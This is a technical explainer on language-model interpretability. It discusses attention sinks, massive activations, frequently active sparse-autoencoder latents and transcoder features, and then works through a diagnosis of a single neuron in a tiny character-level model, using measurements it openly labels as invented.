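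The other explanation is that sinks let a head control how much it contributes. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tests a direct replacement, a gate that multiplies the attention output by values computed from the current query. Models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with this gate had no attention sink. Sun and colleagues found the same with 7-billion-parameter models, but the sinks remained when they used gates that could not respond to context, one with fixed values and one that depended only on position. These results are strong evidence for the gating explanation, because a gate that multiplies the output supplies no constant, yet it largely removed both sinks and massive activations.

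The gating account also has a problem, because the key and value fixed at zero should have let GPT-2 switch heads off too. They may not have been enough because the zero key always has a score of 0, so the model can only attend to it by lowering the scores of all the other tokens.

The two accounts are partly compatible. In the formula p v₁ + (1 − p) v̄, the vector v₁ can be constant while p varies with the context. Setting the massive activations to their means preserves v₁ and still lets p vary. The fact that this does no harm therefore shows that v₁ is constant, but not that its contribution, p v₁, is constant.

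### Separating sinks from massive activations

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but researchers disagree about how much they depend on each other. The 2024 paper found that attention became concentrated on the affected tokens once massive activations appeared, and concluded that the activations cause the concentration. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. We would expect this order if massive activations helped to create sinks, but it doesn't show that sinks require them.

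Sun and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with one change at a time. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that concentrate on the first token:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
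| Context-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With the bounded function, the largest activation fell by 96% and sinks became more common. When training omitted the loss on early positions, the largest activation rose tenfold and the sink ratio fell by more than two-thirds. Perplexity was no worse in any of these runs, so massive activations and sinks don't require each other. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradients that pass through the attention values also suppressed massive activations, while the sinks persisted.

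Despite these results, massive activations may still matter to sinks in existing models. Sun and colleagues argue that in the standard design, normalisation turns the massive activations into a nearly constant vector, which gives the sink a stable key that heads can easily single out. In models trained without massive activations, the first token comes to stand out in another way. Deleting massive activations from a finished model is therefore much more harmful than training a model without them.

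The loss of sinks at longer contexts also suggests that they help heads ignore distant text, as Sun and colleagues argue. They found that heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens. Reducing the head size from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1%, perhaps because the heads had too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others, but it also raised perplexity to 11.3.

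In a model with context-dependent gates and no attention sinks, a neuron can't switch off attention heads by raising their attention to the first token, as neuron 3594 does in GPT-2. It could still switch them off through the gates, so a search for such neurons in newer models should measure their effect on gate values as well as on attention.

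## Frequently active latents in sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work on frequently active units concerns sparse autoencoders, in which each learned direction has its own unit, called a latent. In this work, "dense" usually means active on more than 10% of tokens, so a dense latent can be inactive on most of a text, unlike a neuron that fires on nearly every token.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

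Given a residual stream vector x, the autoencoder computes a list of latents f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

A sparse autoencoder has the same form as an MLP block, but researchers train it to reproduce its own input. Latent i adds fᵢ times its decoder vector, just as a neuron adds a(x) w_out. There are many more latents than entries in x: a typical autoencoder for Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents for a stream with 2,304 entries.

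Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping most latents at zero. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest latents on each token. JumpReLU autoencoders set a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold, and training adds a penalty λ for every latent that stays active.

Researchers hope that each latent represents one recognisable thing that is unrelated to most tokens. Latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens don't match this expectation, and the text that activates them often has no obvious theme, so researchers suspected these latents were artifacts of training.

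The usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent frequently active latents. As Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in a 2025 research post, the average penalty per token is λ times the sum of all latents' firing frequencies. One latent that fires on half of the tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 5,000 latents that each fire on 0.01%. If no other latent covers a direction, a latent that reconstructs a component of size a along it reduces the squared error by a², so firing lowers the total loss whenever a² exceeds λ. The autoencoder will therefore learn dense latents for a direction along which most tokens have large components, whether or not the model uses that direction.

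### Retraining without the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model. They trained TopK autoencoders on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the residual stream and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

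With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

If the training method created dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have replaced the old, so dense latents evidently depend on something in the residual stream. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses it. The residual stream probably had smaller components along the control directions on a typical token, since the latents for those directions rarely fired. Removing directions with equally large components would have been a stronger control. However, most dense latents have little of their length in the five directions along which the stream varies most, so large variance alone is unlikely to explain them.

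Dense latents are more reliable as a group than individually. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds learned different dense latents that spanned the same subspace. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest this happens because, when several signals are present on most tokens, an autoencoder can represent mixtures of them almost as efficiently as the signals themselves. A dense latent that looks meaningless could therefore be a mixture of two meaningful signals.

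### Opposite pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. To measure this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave each latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(enc_i, enc_j) × cos(dec_i, dec_j)

where enc and dec are the latents' encoder and decoder vectors. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but the scores came close to 1 only when both cosines were close to −1. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and in GPT-2 small as well as Gemma 2 2B.

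Pairs arise because a latent can't be negative. If c is the component of the stream along a direction u, one latent can supply it when c is positive and another when c is negative:

max(c, 0) u + max(−c, 0) (−u) = c u

Together, the two latents pass on c exactly, as an always-active linear neuron would. But they are never active on the same token, so if c is positive and negative equally often, each fires on only half of the tokens.

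The decoder bias makes pairs of latents useful even for a component that is always positive. Suppose c is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the bias supplies 5u, the latents supply only the deviations, with one latent for those above the mean and the other for those below. With a threshold of 0.5, each latent fires on 31% of tokens, so on average 0.62 latents are active. A single latent with a bias of 2u would fire on 99.4% of tokens. The pair therefore incurs a lower penalty, although it leaves a small error on tokens where neither latent fires.

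A signal present on every token can thus appear as two latents that each fire on 31% of tokens. A search for latents that fire on nearly every token would miss it, so the 10% cut-off is less loose than it seems.

### What the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B represent

To classify dense latents, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a published set of JumpReLU autoencoders for the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They defined six classes and an automatic test for each:

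| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the start of the text, the last full stop or the last line break | 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | Share of changes in the generated text that go in the intended direction when the latent is boosted | 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the logits | 0.2 |
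| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens that begin with the same character | 90% |
| Meaningful-word | How well the token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires | AUC of 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | 0.75 |

The researchers chose these cut-offs for illustration, and a few latents passed more than one test.

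To find latents that track position, the researchers took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and correlated each token's distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence with the residual stream's component along each decoder vector. They used this component rather than the latent's activation because the activation threshold hides part of the signal. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph were mostly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not reset at line breaks that the researchers added only as formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. The test uses rank correlation, so it may miss latents that oscillate with position.

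Context-binding latents, found in the middle layers, fire on long stretches of text, but the topic they fire on depends on the document. In one text, latent 7541 of layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, while its opposite latent, 2009, was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, one of these two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

To test whether these latents affect the model's output, the researchers generated one continuation of a text normally and another with one latent of a pair boosted. A second language model judged which latent's earlier examples in that text each continuation resembled. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in judgement were in the intended direction. For the 11 best pairs, the second model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when given examples from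 other texts.

This supports the idea that the latents mark the current topic, whatever it is, though they could also represent an abstract property that is hard to name. A dense neuron that worked this way would fail the earlier topic tests. If its high values went with casinos in one text and healthcare in another, no single topic label would explain much of its variance over many texts. Computing the score separately within each text would be a better test.

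Nullspace latents resemble entropy neurons, which also use directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents (about 66) met the cut-off for nullspace latents, but three-quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The researchers replaced the residual stream's component along some of these latents with the constant in the decoder bias, and compared the effect with that of doing the same for 50 random latents. For some nullspace latents, this changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than it did for the random ones. Latent 14325 had the largest effect, and replacing its component lowered the entropy. Freezing the scale of the final normalisation greatly reduced this effect, so the latent affects entropy largely through normalisation. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy,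 and their role is unknown.

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter or letters. Of the 100 tokens that latent 30 affects most, 99 begin with "t". The last layer has 114 alphabet latents, and 21 of them are dense, making up about a fifth of that layer's dense latents. No other layer had dense alphabet latents. The latent for "u" fires on 11% of tokens, but far fewer English words begin with "u", so it must often fire when the next token begins with something else. Other alphabet latents fire much less often, such as the one for "br", which fires on only 0.6% of tokens.

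Meaningful-word latents respond either to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs or to the remaining words. In a test on about 200,000 tokens with part-of-speech labels, many dense latents in the early layers had an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, the AUC is 0.8 if, for example, 80% of the tokens that activate the latent are meaningful words and 80% of the tokens that don't are other words.

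The last class is small. It includes one pair of opposite latents that mostly reconstructs the direction in which the residual stream varies most. Changing the size or sparsity of the autoencoder neither removed such latents nor added many more, and their meaning is unclear.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents, and that some of the rest may be noisy combinations of rarer features. The last layer is better understood than the model as a whole, since nullspace and alphabet latents make up as much as 60% of its dense latents. The researchers also checked for opposite pairs in GPT-2 small. However, the classes come from one 2024 model, and there seems to be no published equivalent for a newer one.

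### Penalising frequent latents

If dense latents are artifacts, it makes sense to train autoencoders without them. The Google DeepMind post proposes replacing the usual penalty with

λ Σ ωᵢ (1 + ωᵢ / ω₀)

where ωᵢ is latent i's firing frequency in a training batch. The extra term is small for frequencies well below ω₀ and dominates above it. Here is the penalty, divided by λ, for three ways to produce the same average number of active latents:

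| Latents | Usual penalty | New penalty, ω₀ = 0.1 | New penalty, ω₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that fires on 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| Ten that fire on 5% each | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 500 that fire on 0.1% each | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.55 |

The team tested both values of ω₀ by training sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, an instruction-tuned model. The new penalty removed most of the frequent latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged, particularly with ω₀ = 0.1. At the same sparsity, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the usual penalty but compared well with TopK autoencoders.

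To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each latent from examples, then predict how strongly it would fire on other text. Each latent's score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. They recommend weighting these scores by firing frequency, because a few frequent but meaningless latents barely change a plain average. Suppose 990 latents fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, while ten fire on 50% and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.79, but the weighted average is 0.22.

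The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. The new penalty usually did better than the old one on the weighted measure, but this is weak evidence that the removed latents were artifacts. A latent can score poorly because it is meaningless or because its meaning is hard to describe from short examples, as it would be for the context-binding latents.

The penalty could also split a frequent latent into several rarer ones. When ω₀ is 0.1, replacing one latent that fires on 50% of tokens with ten that each fire on 5% cuts the penalty by three-quarters, even though the ten may together carry the same signal. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, and say it is unclear whether anyone should remove frequent latents at all. In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the penalty, a reader objected that splitting real dense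 signals would take the autoencoder further from the model's own features. One of the researchers replied that something like this was plausible, and that they would have checked further if they were continuing this line of work.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against such penalties. The retraining experiment makes it hard to treat dense latents as mere artifacts. But a penalty could still be useful for someone who wants readable latents and doesn't mind if they split up a continuous signal. Comparing the subspace of the removed latents with that of their replacements would show how much the signal is split.

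### Dense features in transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its units, usually called features, therefore describe a computation, whereas an autoencoder's latents describe the vector at one point in the model. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of several later MLP blocks.

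In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examine the ten most frequently active features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had often assumed that such features were noise, but found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including features for content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence could end. They were surprised to find such features, because a transcoder this large could have split them into rarer ones. They present the note as preliminary, and plausible labels for six features are only modest evidence.

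These features don't form opposite pairs. The two with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for words unlikely to end a sentence and the other for possible sentence endings, had a decoder similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic points out that there is no reason to expect pairs here, because two latents can represent opposite sides of one direction without the model computing two opposite transformations. The opposite pairs in autoencoders are therefore no reason to expect the same of dense neurons.

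### How much carries over to neurons

An autoencoder's decoder bias can supply a constant without reducing sparsity, so a purely constant signal needs no latent. A dense latent that persists through training therefore suggests a signal that varies, though this is an inference, not a measured result. If the constant neuron A were the only source of a direction in the stream, the bias could supply 1.75 w_out and no latent would be needed. For the character neuron C, the bias could supply 0.5 w_out, and a latent would add the other 2.5 w_out on each "e".

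The argument adds little for a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, since its activation obviously varies. It matters more for one that fires on nearly every token, but an appendix result from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues complicates it even there. Some of the most frequently active latents have decoder vectors that align with the decoder bias. These latents may adjust the strength of a vector that all tokens share, or training may have left part of the constant in them. Measuring how much their activations vary would help distinguish the two.

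The argument is weaker for neurons. An MLP block can also have an output bias, but ordinary training doesn't penalise active neurons, so it is less likely to eliminate a constant one. Weight decay could even favour a constant neuron. A dense latent is therefore better evidence of a varying signal than a dense neuron.

A latent in the residual stream also doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron. The position signal behind it could come from attention heads, many neurons or both. The latents themselves may also be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

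Transcoder features can be compared more directly with the MLP's neurons, because both have the same inputs and outputs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. For gated neurons, they used the sum of the gate and input weights for positive activations and the difference for negative ones.

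In one transcoder about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the features but 63.8% of feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features were also more likely to reappear in a transcoder trained from another seed. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared, of which 7,600 were neuron features. In autoencoders, by contrast, the subspace spanned by the dense latents was stable across seeds, but the individual latents were not.

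Shabalin and Piotrowski searched Gemma 3 4B for features like those that track the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Seven of the eight clear examples in layer 20 closely followed the activation of a single neuron. MLP neurons in a 2025 model therefore carry this kind of position signal, although the comparison doesn't show how often these neurons fire.

Firing frequencies don't carry over directly from neurons to their features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron. If that ratio held for an always-active neuron, its feature would be active on about 34% of tokens, which is far from constant.

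The comparison also covers the wrong activations for most questions about dense neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 32 to 128 strongest neuron activations on each token, out of 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. A neuron with a moderate activation on every token might never be included. Neuron features were also almost absent from the early layers, where most of GPT-2's dense neurons and most of Gemma's part-of-speech latents are found. In two public cross-layer transcoders, features that contributed more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, so Anthropic's dense features may not correspond to dense neurons either.

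We can measure a dense neuron's direct effect on a residual stream latent by taking the dot product of the neuron's output weights and the latent's encoder vector. If the autoencoder reads the stream just after the neuron's MLP block, this product is the change in the latent's pre-activation per unit of the neuron's activation. Suppose the product is 0.4 and the neuron's activation ranges from 1.0 to 2.5, as position neuron B's does. The neuron's contribution to the pre-activation then varies by at most 0.6. If the pre-activation ranges over 10 units in ordinary text, most of that variation must come from other sources, and the latent's label is weak evidence of what the neuron does.

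## Diagnosing one neuron in a character-level model

In a very small model, we can record each neuron's activation on every name in the dataset and calculate exactly how the neuron changes the score of each possible next letter, so we don't need a sparse autoencoder.

### The model and the neuron

*microgpt* (Andrej Karpathy, 2026) presents a complete language model in 200 lines of Python. The model trains on about 32,000 first names and generates new ones letter by letter, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Its vocabulary is the 26 lowercase letters and a boundary symbol that marks the start and end of each name. The model finishes a name by generating this symbol.

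The model is a simplified GPT-2 with 4,192 parameters. It has a residual stream of 16 entries and a single layer, with four attention heads and 64 MLP neurons that use ReLU. It has no bias parameters. Normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, without a learned scale. Each of the 16 positions has a learned vector, which the model adds to the vector for the current character.

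The MLP block feeds directly into the output matrix W_U, without the usual final normalisation. A neuron with activation a(x) therefore adds exactly a(x) W_U w_out to the logits, where W_U w_out is a fixed vector of 27 numbers. In larger models, this product only approximates the neuron's contribution.

The neuron diagnosed here, all its measurements, and the model's loss of 2.10 nats are invented. The loss is lower than the roughly 2.37 nats Karpathy reports after 1,000 training steps, so we assume a longer training run.

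The neuron fires on every character of every name in the dataset. There are only 18,279 strings of up to three letters, including the empty one, so we can also run them all and confirm that the neuron fires on every one. There are too many longer strings to check them all.

### A sequence of substitutes

We overwrite the neuron's activation with increasingly informative values and measure the loss each time. "Position" means the number of letters so far, so the boundary symbol at the start has position 0.

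| Replacement for the activation | Loss | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.30 | 0% |
| Overall mean | 2.16 | 70% |
| Mean for the current character | 2.15 | 75% |
| Mean for the current position | 2.11 | 95% |
| None (original activation) | 2.10 | 100% |

A loss of 2.10 is equivalent to choosing among about 8.2 equally likely symbols (e^2.10), and a loss of 2.30 to choosing among about 10. The gap between them is 0.20, and the last column is

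recovered share = (L_zero − L_substitute) / (L_zero − L_original)

For the overall mean, this is (2.30 − 2.16) / 0.20 = 70%. Researchers use the same calculation to evaluate sparse autoencoders, with the autoencoder's reconstruction as the substitute. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and one that is always zero scores 0%. A substitute scores below 0% if it raises the loss more than zero does.

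The results suggest that the neuron mostly supplies a constant, adds a length signal and carries little that is specific to characters, but the 70% depends heavily on how much setting the neuron to zero raises the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2% on this scale for its largest autoencoder, but prefers to measure how much less training compute a model with the same loss would need. If zeroing the activations raised the loss by 8 nats, for example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.14 nats.

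Evidence from Li and Janson also suggests that zero is a poor reference point. They compared ablation methods with a more careful one, which takes the replacement value from a matched prompt with different names. Mean ablation's results had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that method's results, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

The overall mean is therefore a better baseline for the part of the activation that varies. It leaves 0.06 of the loss unrecovered, of which the position mean recovers 0.05 (83%) and the character mean recovers 0.01 (17%). Unlike the 70%, these two shares don't depend on the size of the neuron's constant.

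Even the 17% may have little to do with letters. At position 0, the model has received only the boundary symbol, so the neuron's activation is identical in every name, and both the character mean and the position mean reproduce it exactly. To measure how much position 0 contributes, we can replace the activation with one of two values, one for the boundary symbol and one for all letters. If the loss is also 2.15, distinguishing between letters adds nothing.

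### The same letter at different positions

Letters and positions are correlated in names, which often start with consonants, so each can stand in for the other. To separate them, we compare the same letter at different positions. For simplicity, suppose that "a" and "k" occur only at three positions. "A" is there 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and "k" 60%, 30% and 10% of the time:

| Letter | Position 1 | Position 3 | Position 6 | Average over its occurrences |
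|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.65 |
| k | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

The averages in the last column differ by 0.98 in favor of "a", but nearly all of that gap comes from where the letters occur. At any one position, the difference is only 0.1. For a true character neuron, each row would be roughly constant and the rows would differ.

We can also replace the neuron's activation with its mean for each combination of character and position. Suppose this gives a loss of 2.105. That is only 0.005 lower than the loss with means for position alone, but 0.045 lower than the loss with means for character alone. The neuron may carry a little information about letters, but position matters far more.

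There are 391 combinations, including the one for the boundary symbol. Some are very rare, so we should compute the means on one set of names and the loss on another, as in the earlier tests. For any combination with fewer than 20 examples, we can use the position mean instead.

Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean can understate how much the neuron matters. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a model, instead replaces an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. Here, that would be the neuron's activation at the same position in a random other name. This doubles the expected squared error compared with using the mean, so the loss should rise to about 2.12. A much larger rise would mean that the variation within a position matters more than the test with the mean suggests.

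Gains and losses on different names can cancel in the average loss, so it is also worth recording the change for each name, or the divergence between the two sets of predictions. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives examples of false explanations that pass the test, and such cancellation is a common feature of them.

### Adding a linear substitute

The next substitute is a fitted linear function of the neuron's input. In this model it is guaranteed to recover 100% of the gap, because a ReLU neuron without a bias computes w_in · x whenever it fires, and this one always fires, so the fitted function is the same as the neuron. The test would be informative in a version of the model with GELU or gated neurons.

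The perfect fit doesn't contradict the position account, because the neuron's input contains position. Let t be the character's vector, p the position's vector and h the output of the attention block. With ρ₀ and ρ as the two scales that normalisation divides by, the activation is

w_in · x = (w_in · t / ρ₀ + w_in · p / ρ₀ + w_in · h) / ρ

We can calculate each part separately. For the letter "k", the results might be:

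| Part of the activation | Position 1 | Position 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Position vector | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Attention | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The neuron is perfectly linear, and almost all of its change between these positions comes from the position vectors. The linear fit would have been just as good if the change had come from the character vectors instead.

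Only the changes in this table are meaningful. We could add any vector to all 16 position vectors and subtract it from all 27 character vectors without changing the model's output, which would move a constant from one row to the other. So we can't tell from the split which set of vectors supplies the neuron's constant. Even the changes are only approximately comparable if the scales differ between positions.

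Training may have produced a constant here because the model lacks bias parameters. Adding an output bias and retraining would test this. Weight decay can't be the reason, because Karpathy's training code doesn't use it.

### Does the neuron help to end names?

A length signal would help the model predict when a name ends. If this neuron contributes to that prediction, the entry for the boundary symbol in W_U w_out should be higher than the entries for letters.

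Suppose the boundary symbol's entry is 1.0 higher than every letter's. The activation rises from about 0.3 at position 1 to 2.5 at position 6, and this increase multiplies the odds of ending the name by e^2.2, or about 9.

This also predicts that mean ablation should do most of its harm on later letters. If the overall mean is 1.2, using it at position 6 multiplies the odds of ending by e^−1.3 ≈ 0.27. A correct probability of 40% falls to 15%, which raises the expected loss there by about 0.18 nats. At position 1, the mean makes ending about 2.5 times as likely, but names almost never end there, so the loss barely rises. If the harm fell mainly on the first few letters, the neuron would have to be doing something else, such as favouring vowels after an initial consonant.

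A high entry for the boundary symbol isn't evidence of a length signal on its own. Many names end in "a", so a neuron that responded only to "a" could have the same output weights. For a more direct test, we can fix the activation at 2.5 from the third letter onwards and generate a few thousand names, which should be shorter than usual. This test should use a temperature of 1, because Karpathy's script divides the logits by a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the neuron's effect on the log-odds.

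### New names, longer strings and another seed

The script's printed losses are unsuitable for these comparisons because each one is for a single name. Karpathy describes the loss as falling to about 2.37, presumably a smoothed value. In *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, an annotated copy that generates the same 20 names, the last printed loss is 2.65. A difference of 0.01 between two substitutes is far smaller than such fluctuations, so we need to compare them on the same set of thousands of names.

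The original script trains on one name per step, so after 1,000 steps about 31,000 names are still unseen. For a longer run, we could set aside a tenth of the names, or about 3,200. If the difference in loss between the character mean and the overall mean has a standard deviation of 0.15 across these names, its standard error is 0.15/√3,200 ≈ 0.003. The 95% interval for a difference of 0.01 is then roughly 0.005 to 0.015, or 2% to 8% of the gap, so the effect is probably real but small.

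Testing longer strings is harder because the model has only 16 positions, just enough for the initial boundary symbol and the longest names, which have about 15 letters. The vectors for positions 11 to 15 have also had little training. Within this limit, we can join two names. In "annakara", the "k" of "kara" moves from position 1 to position 5, so the position account predicts a much higher activation than in "kara" alone. We can also shuffle the letters of a name to test whether the neuron responds to length or to how complete the name looks. Going beyond 15 letters requires a larger position table and new training data, such as city names.

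The last repetition uses a second training seed. Changing the seed at the top of the script changes both the initial weights and the order of the names, so neuron 12 in the new model doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the old one. We therefore have to search all 64 neurons for a similar activation pattern. Not finding one is weak evidence against the diagnosis, since few of the GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied recurred across seeds. The new model may split the length signal across several neurons. We can test this by replacing the activations of each of the 64 neurons with their position means, first one neuron at a time and then in groups.

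### When neurons compensate for one another

A neuron can seem unimportant because other neurons offset the effect of removing it. In the one-layer model, ablating one neuron cannot change the activations of the others, because all 64 receive the same input and only the output matrix comes after them. But the neurons' effects on the logits can still overlap or cancel.

For small changes, the loss increases roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose removing either of two neurons raises the loss by 0.01. Removing both raises it by about 0.02 if their effects are unrelated and by about 0.04 if they are identical. If the effects cancel exactly, removing both leaves the loss unchanged. Ablating neurons in pairs can therefore reveal relationships that ablating them one at a time does not.

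If the model has a second layer, which requires changing only one number in Karpathy's script, later neurons can respond to the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which forces a model to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that several models also compensated for the ablation of individual attention heads, on a broad sample of training text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and it varied from head to head.

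Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already counteract the ablated component in the intact model, whereas "compensation" suggests that they switch on when it is missing. Suppose a first-layer neuron raises the end-of-name logit by 1.0, and a second-layer neuron responds by lowering it by 0.6, for a net effect of 0.4. If we ablate the first neuron, the second stops subtracting 0.6, so the logit falls by only 0.4. An observer might conclude that the second neuron had switched on to replace the missing 0.6.

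Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models from 2024 whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually shifted these neurons from their normal activation to their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. Of these units, 68 changed reliably and nearly in proportion to the shift, with 52 opposing the original neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three activation settings predicted those at two intermediate settings fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

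A gradual response doesn't fit well with units that switch on only after a loss. However, the evidence covers only one kind of question and a single answer token, and the researchers chose the later units because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 to 16 may be very different for other questions, answer tokens or units.

Their analysis also shows why zero ablation is so unpredictable for dense neurons. Take two matching inputs on which a neuron has activations a and a′, with midpoint m. Ahmad and colleagues describe any replacement value v by the dose

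λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it is, 0 sets it to the midpoint between its activations on the two inputs, and −1 gives it the activation from the other input. Our neuron has an activation of 2.5 on a six-letter string and 0.9 on a three-letter string, so the midpoint is 1.7. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2.1 on the longer string, which is more than a complete swap. On the shorter string the dose is +2.1, which exaggerates the signal that the string is short. Setting the activation to its overall mean of 1.2 gives doses of −0.6 and +0.6, which are closer to the neutral dose of 0.

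In a two-layer model, we can measure compensation by running each substitute twice. We let the second layer respond normally in the first run, then freeze its neurons and attention outputs at their original values in the second. If mean ablation raises the loss by 0.02 in the first run and by 0.06 in the second, the second layer offsets two-thirds of the increase. Moving the activation only halfway to its mean would then help distinguish the two explanations. Units that already oppose the neuron should change about half as much as under full ablation, while units that switch on only after a large disruption may not change at all.

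### Reading other results

The invented neuron gave a fairly clear result, but the same sequence can produce many others:

| Result | Account it supports | Check that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The overall mean restores nearly all of the loss | A constant that a bias could supply | Measure divergence on the characters where the activation is furthest from its mean |
| The overall mean falls short, but the position mean restores nearly all | A constant plus a position signal | Compare the same letter at different positions, and shuffle the letters |
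| The character mean restores nearly all, and adding position changes little | A character-specific feature | Test whether the previous letter explains the activation better |
| Position and character each restore part, and their combination restores nearly all | A mixture of both signals | Repeat on held-out names, since rare combinations can fit by chance |
| Position and character restore the same part, and their combination restores no more | Undecided, because either could stand in for the other | Run made-up strings in which letters and positions are unrelated |
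| Only a linear function of the input restores nearly all | A linear signal that the labels don't capture | Split the activation into character, position and attention parts, and try new labels |
| No substitute restores much, not even the linear one | A nonlinear response to context | Try labels based on several earlier letters |
| No substitute does any harm, not even zero | An unimportant neuron, or one whose effect others offset | Ablate it together with similar neurons, and freeze later layers |
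| The harm is small, but much larger with later layers frozen | A signal that later components oppose | Change the activation in steps and see whether later units respond in proportion |
| The substitutes differ by less than the sampling error | Undecided | Use more names and compare the losses name by name |
| The result holds on new names but not in a second seed | An account of this neuron only | Look for the same signal across groups of neurons in the new model |
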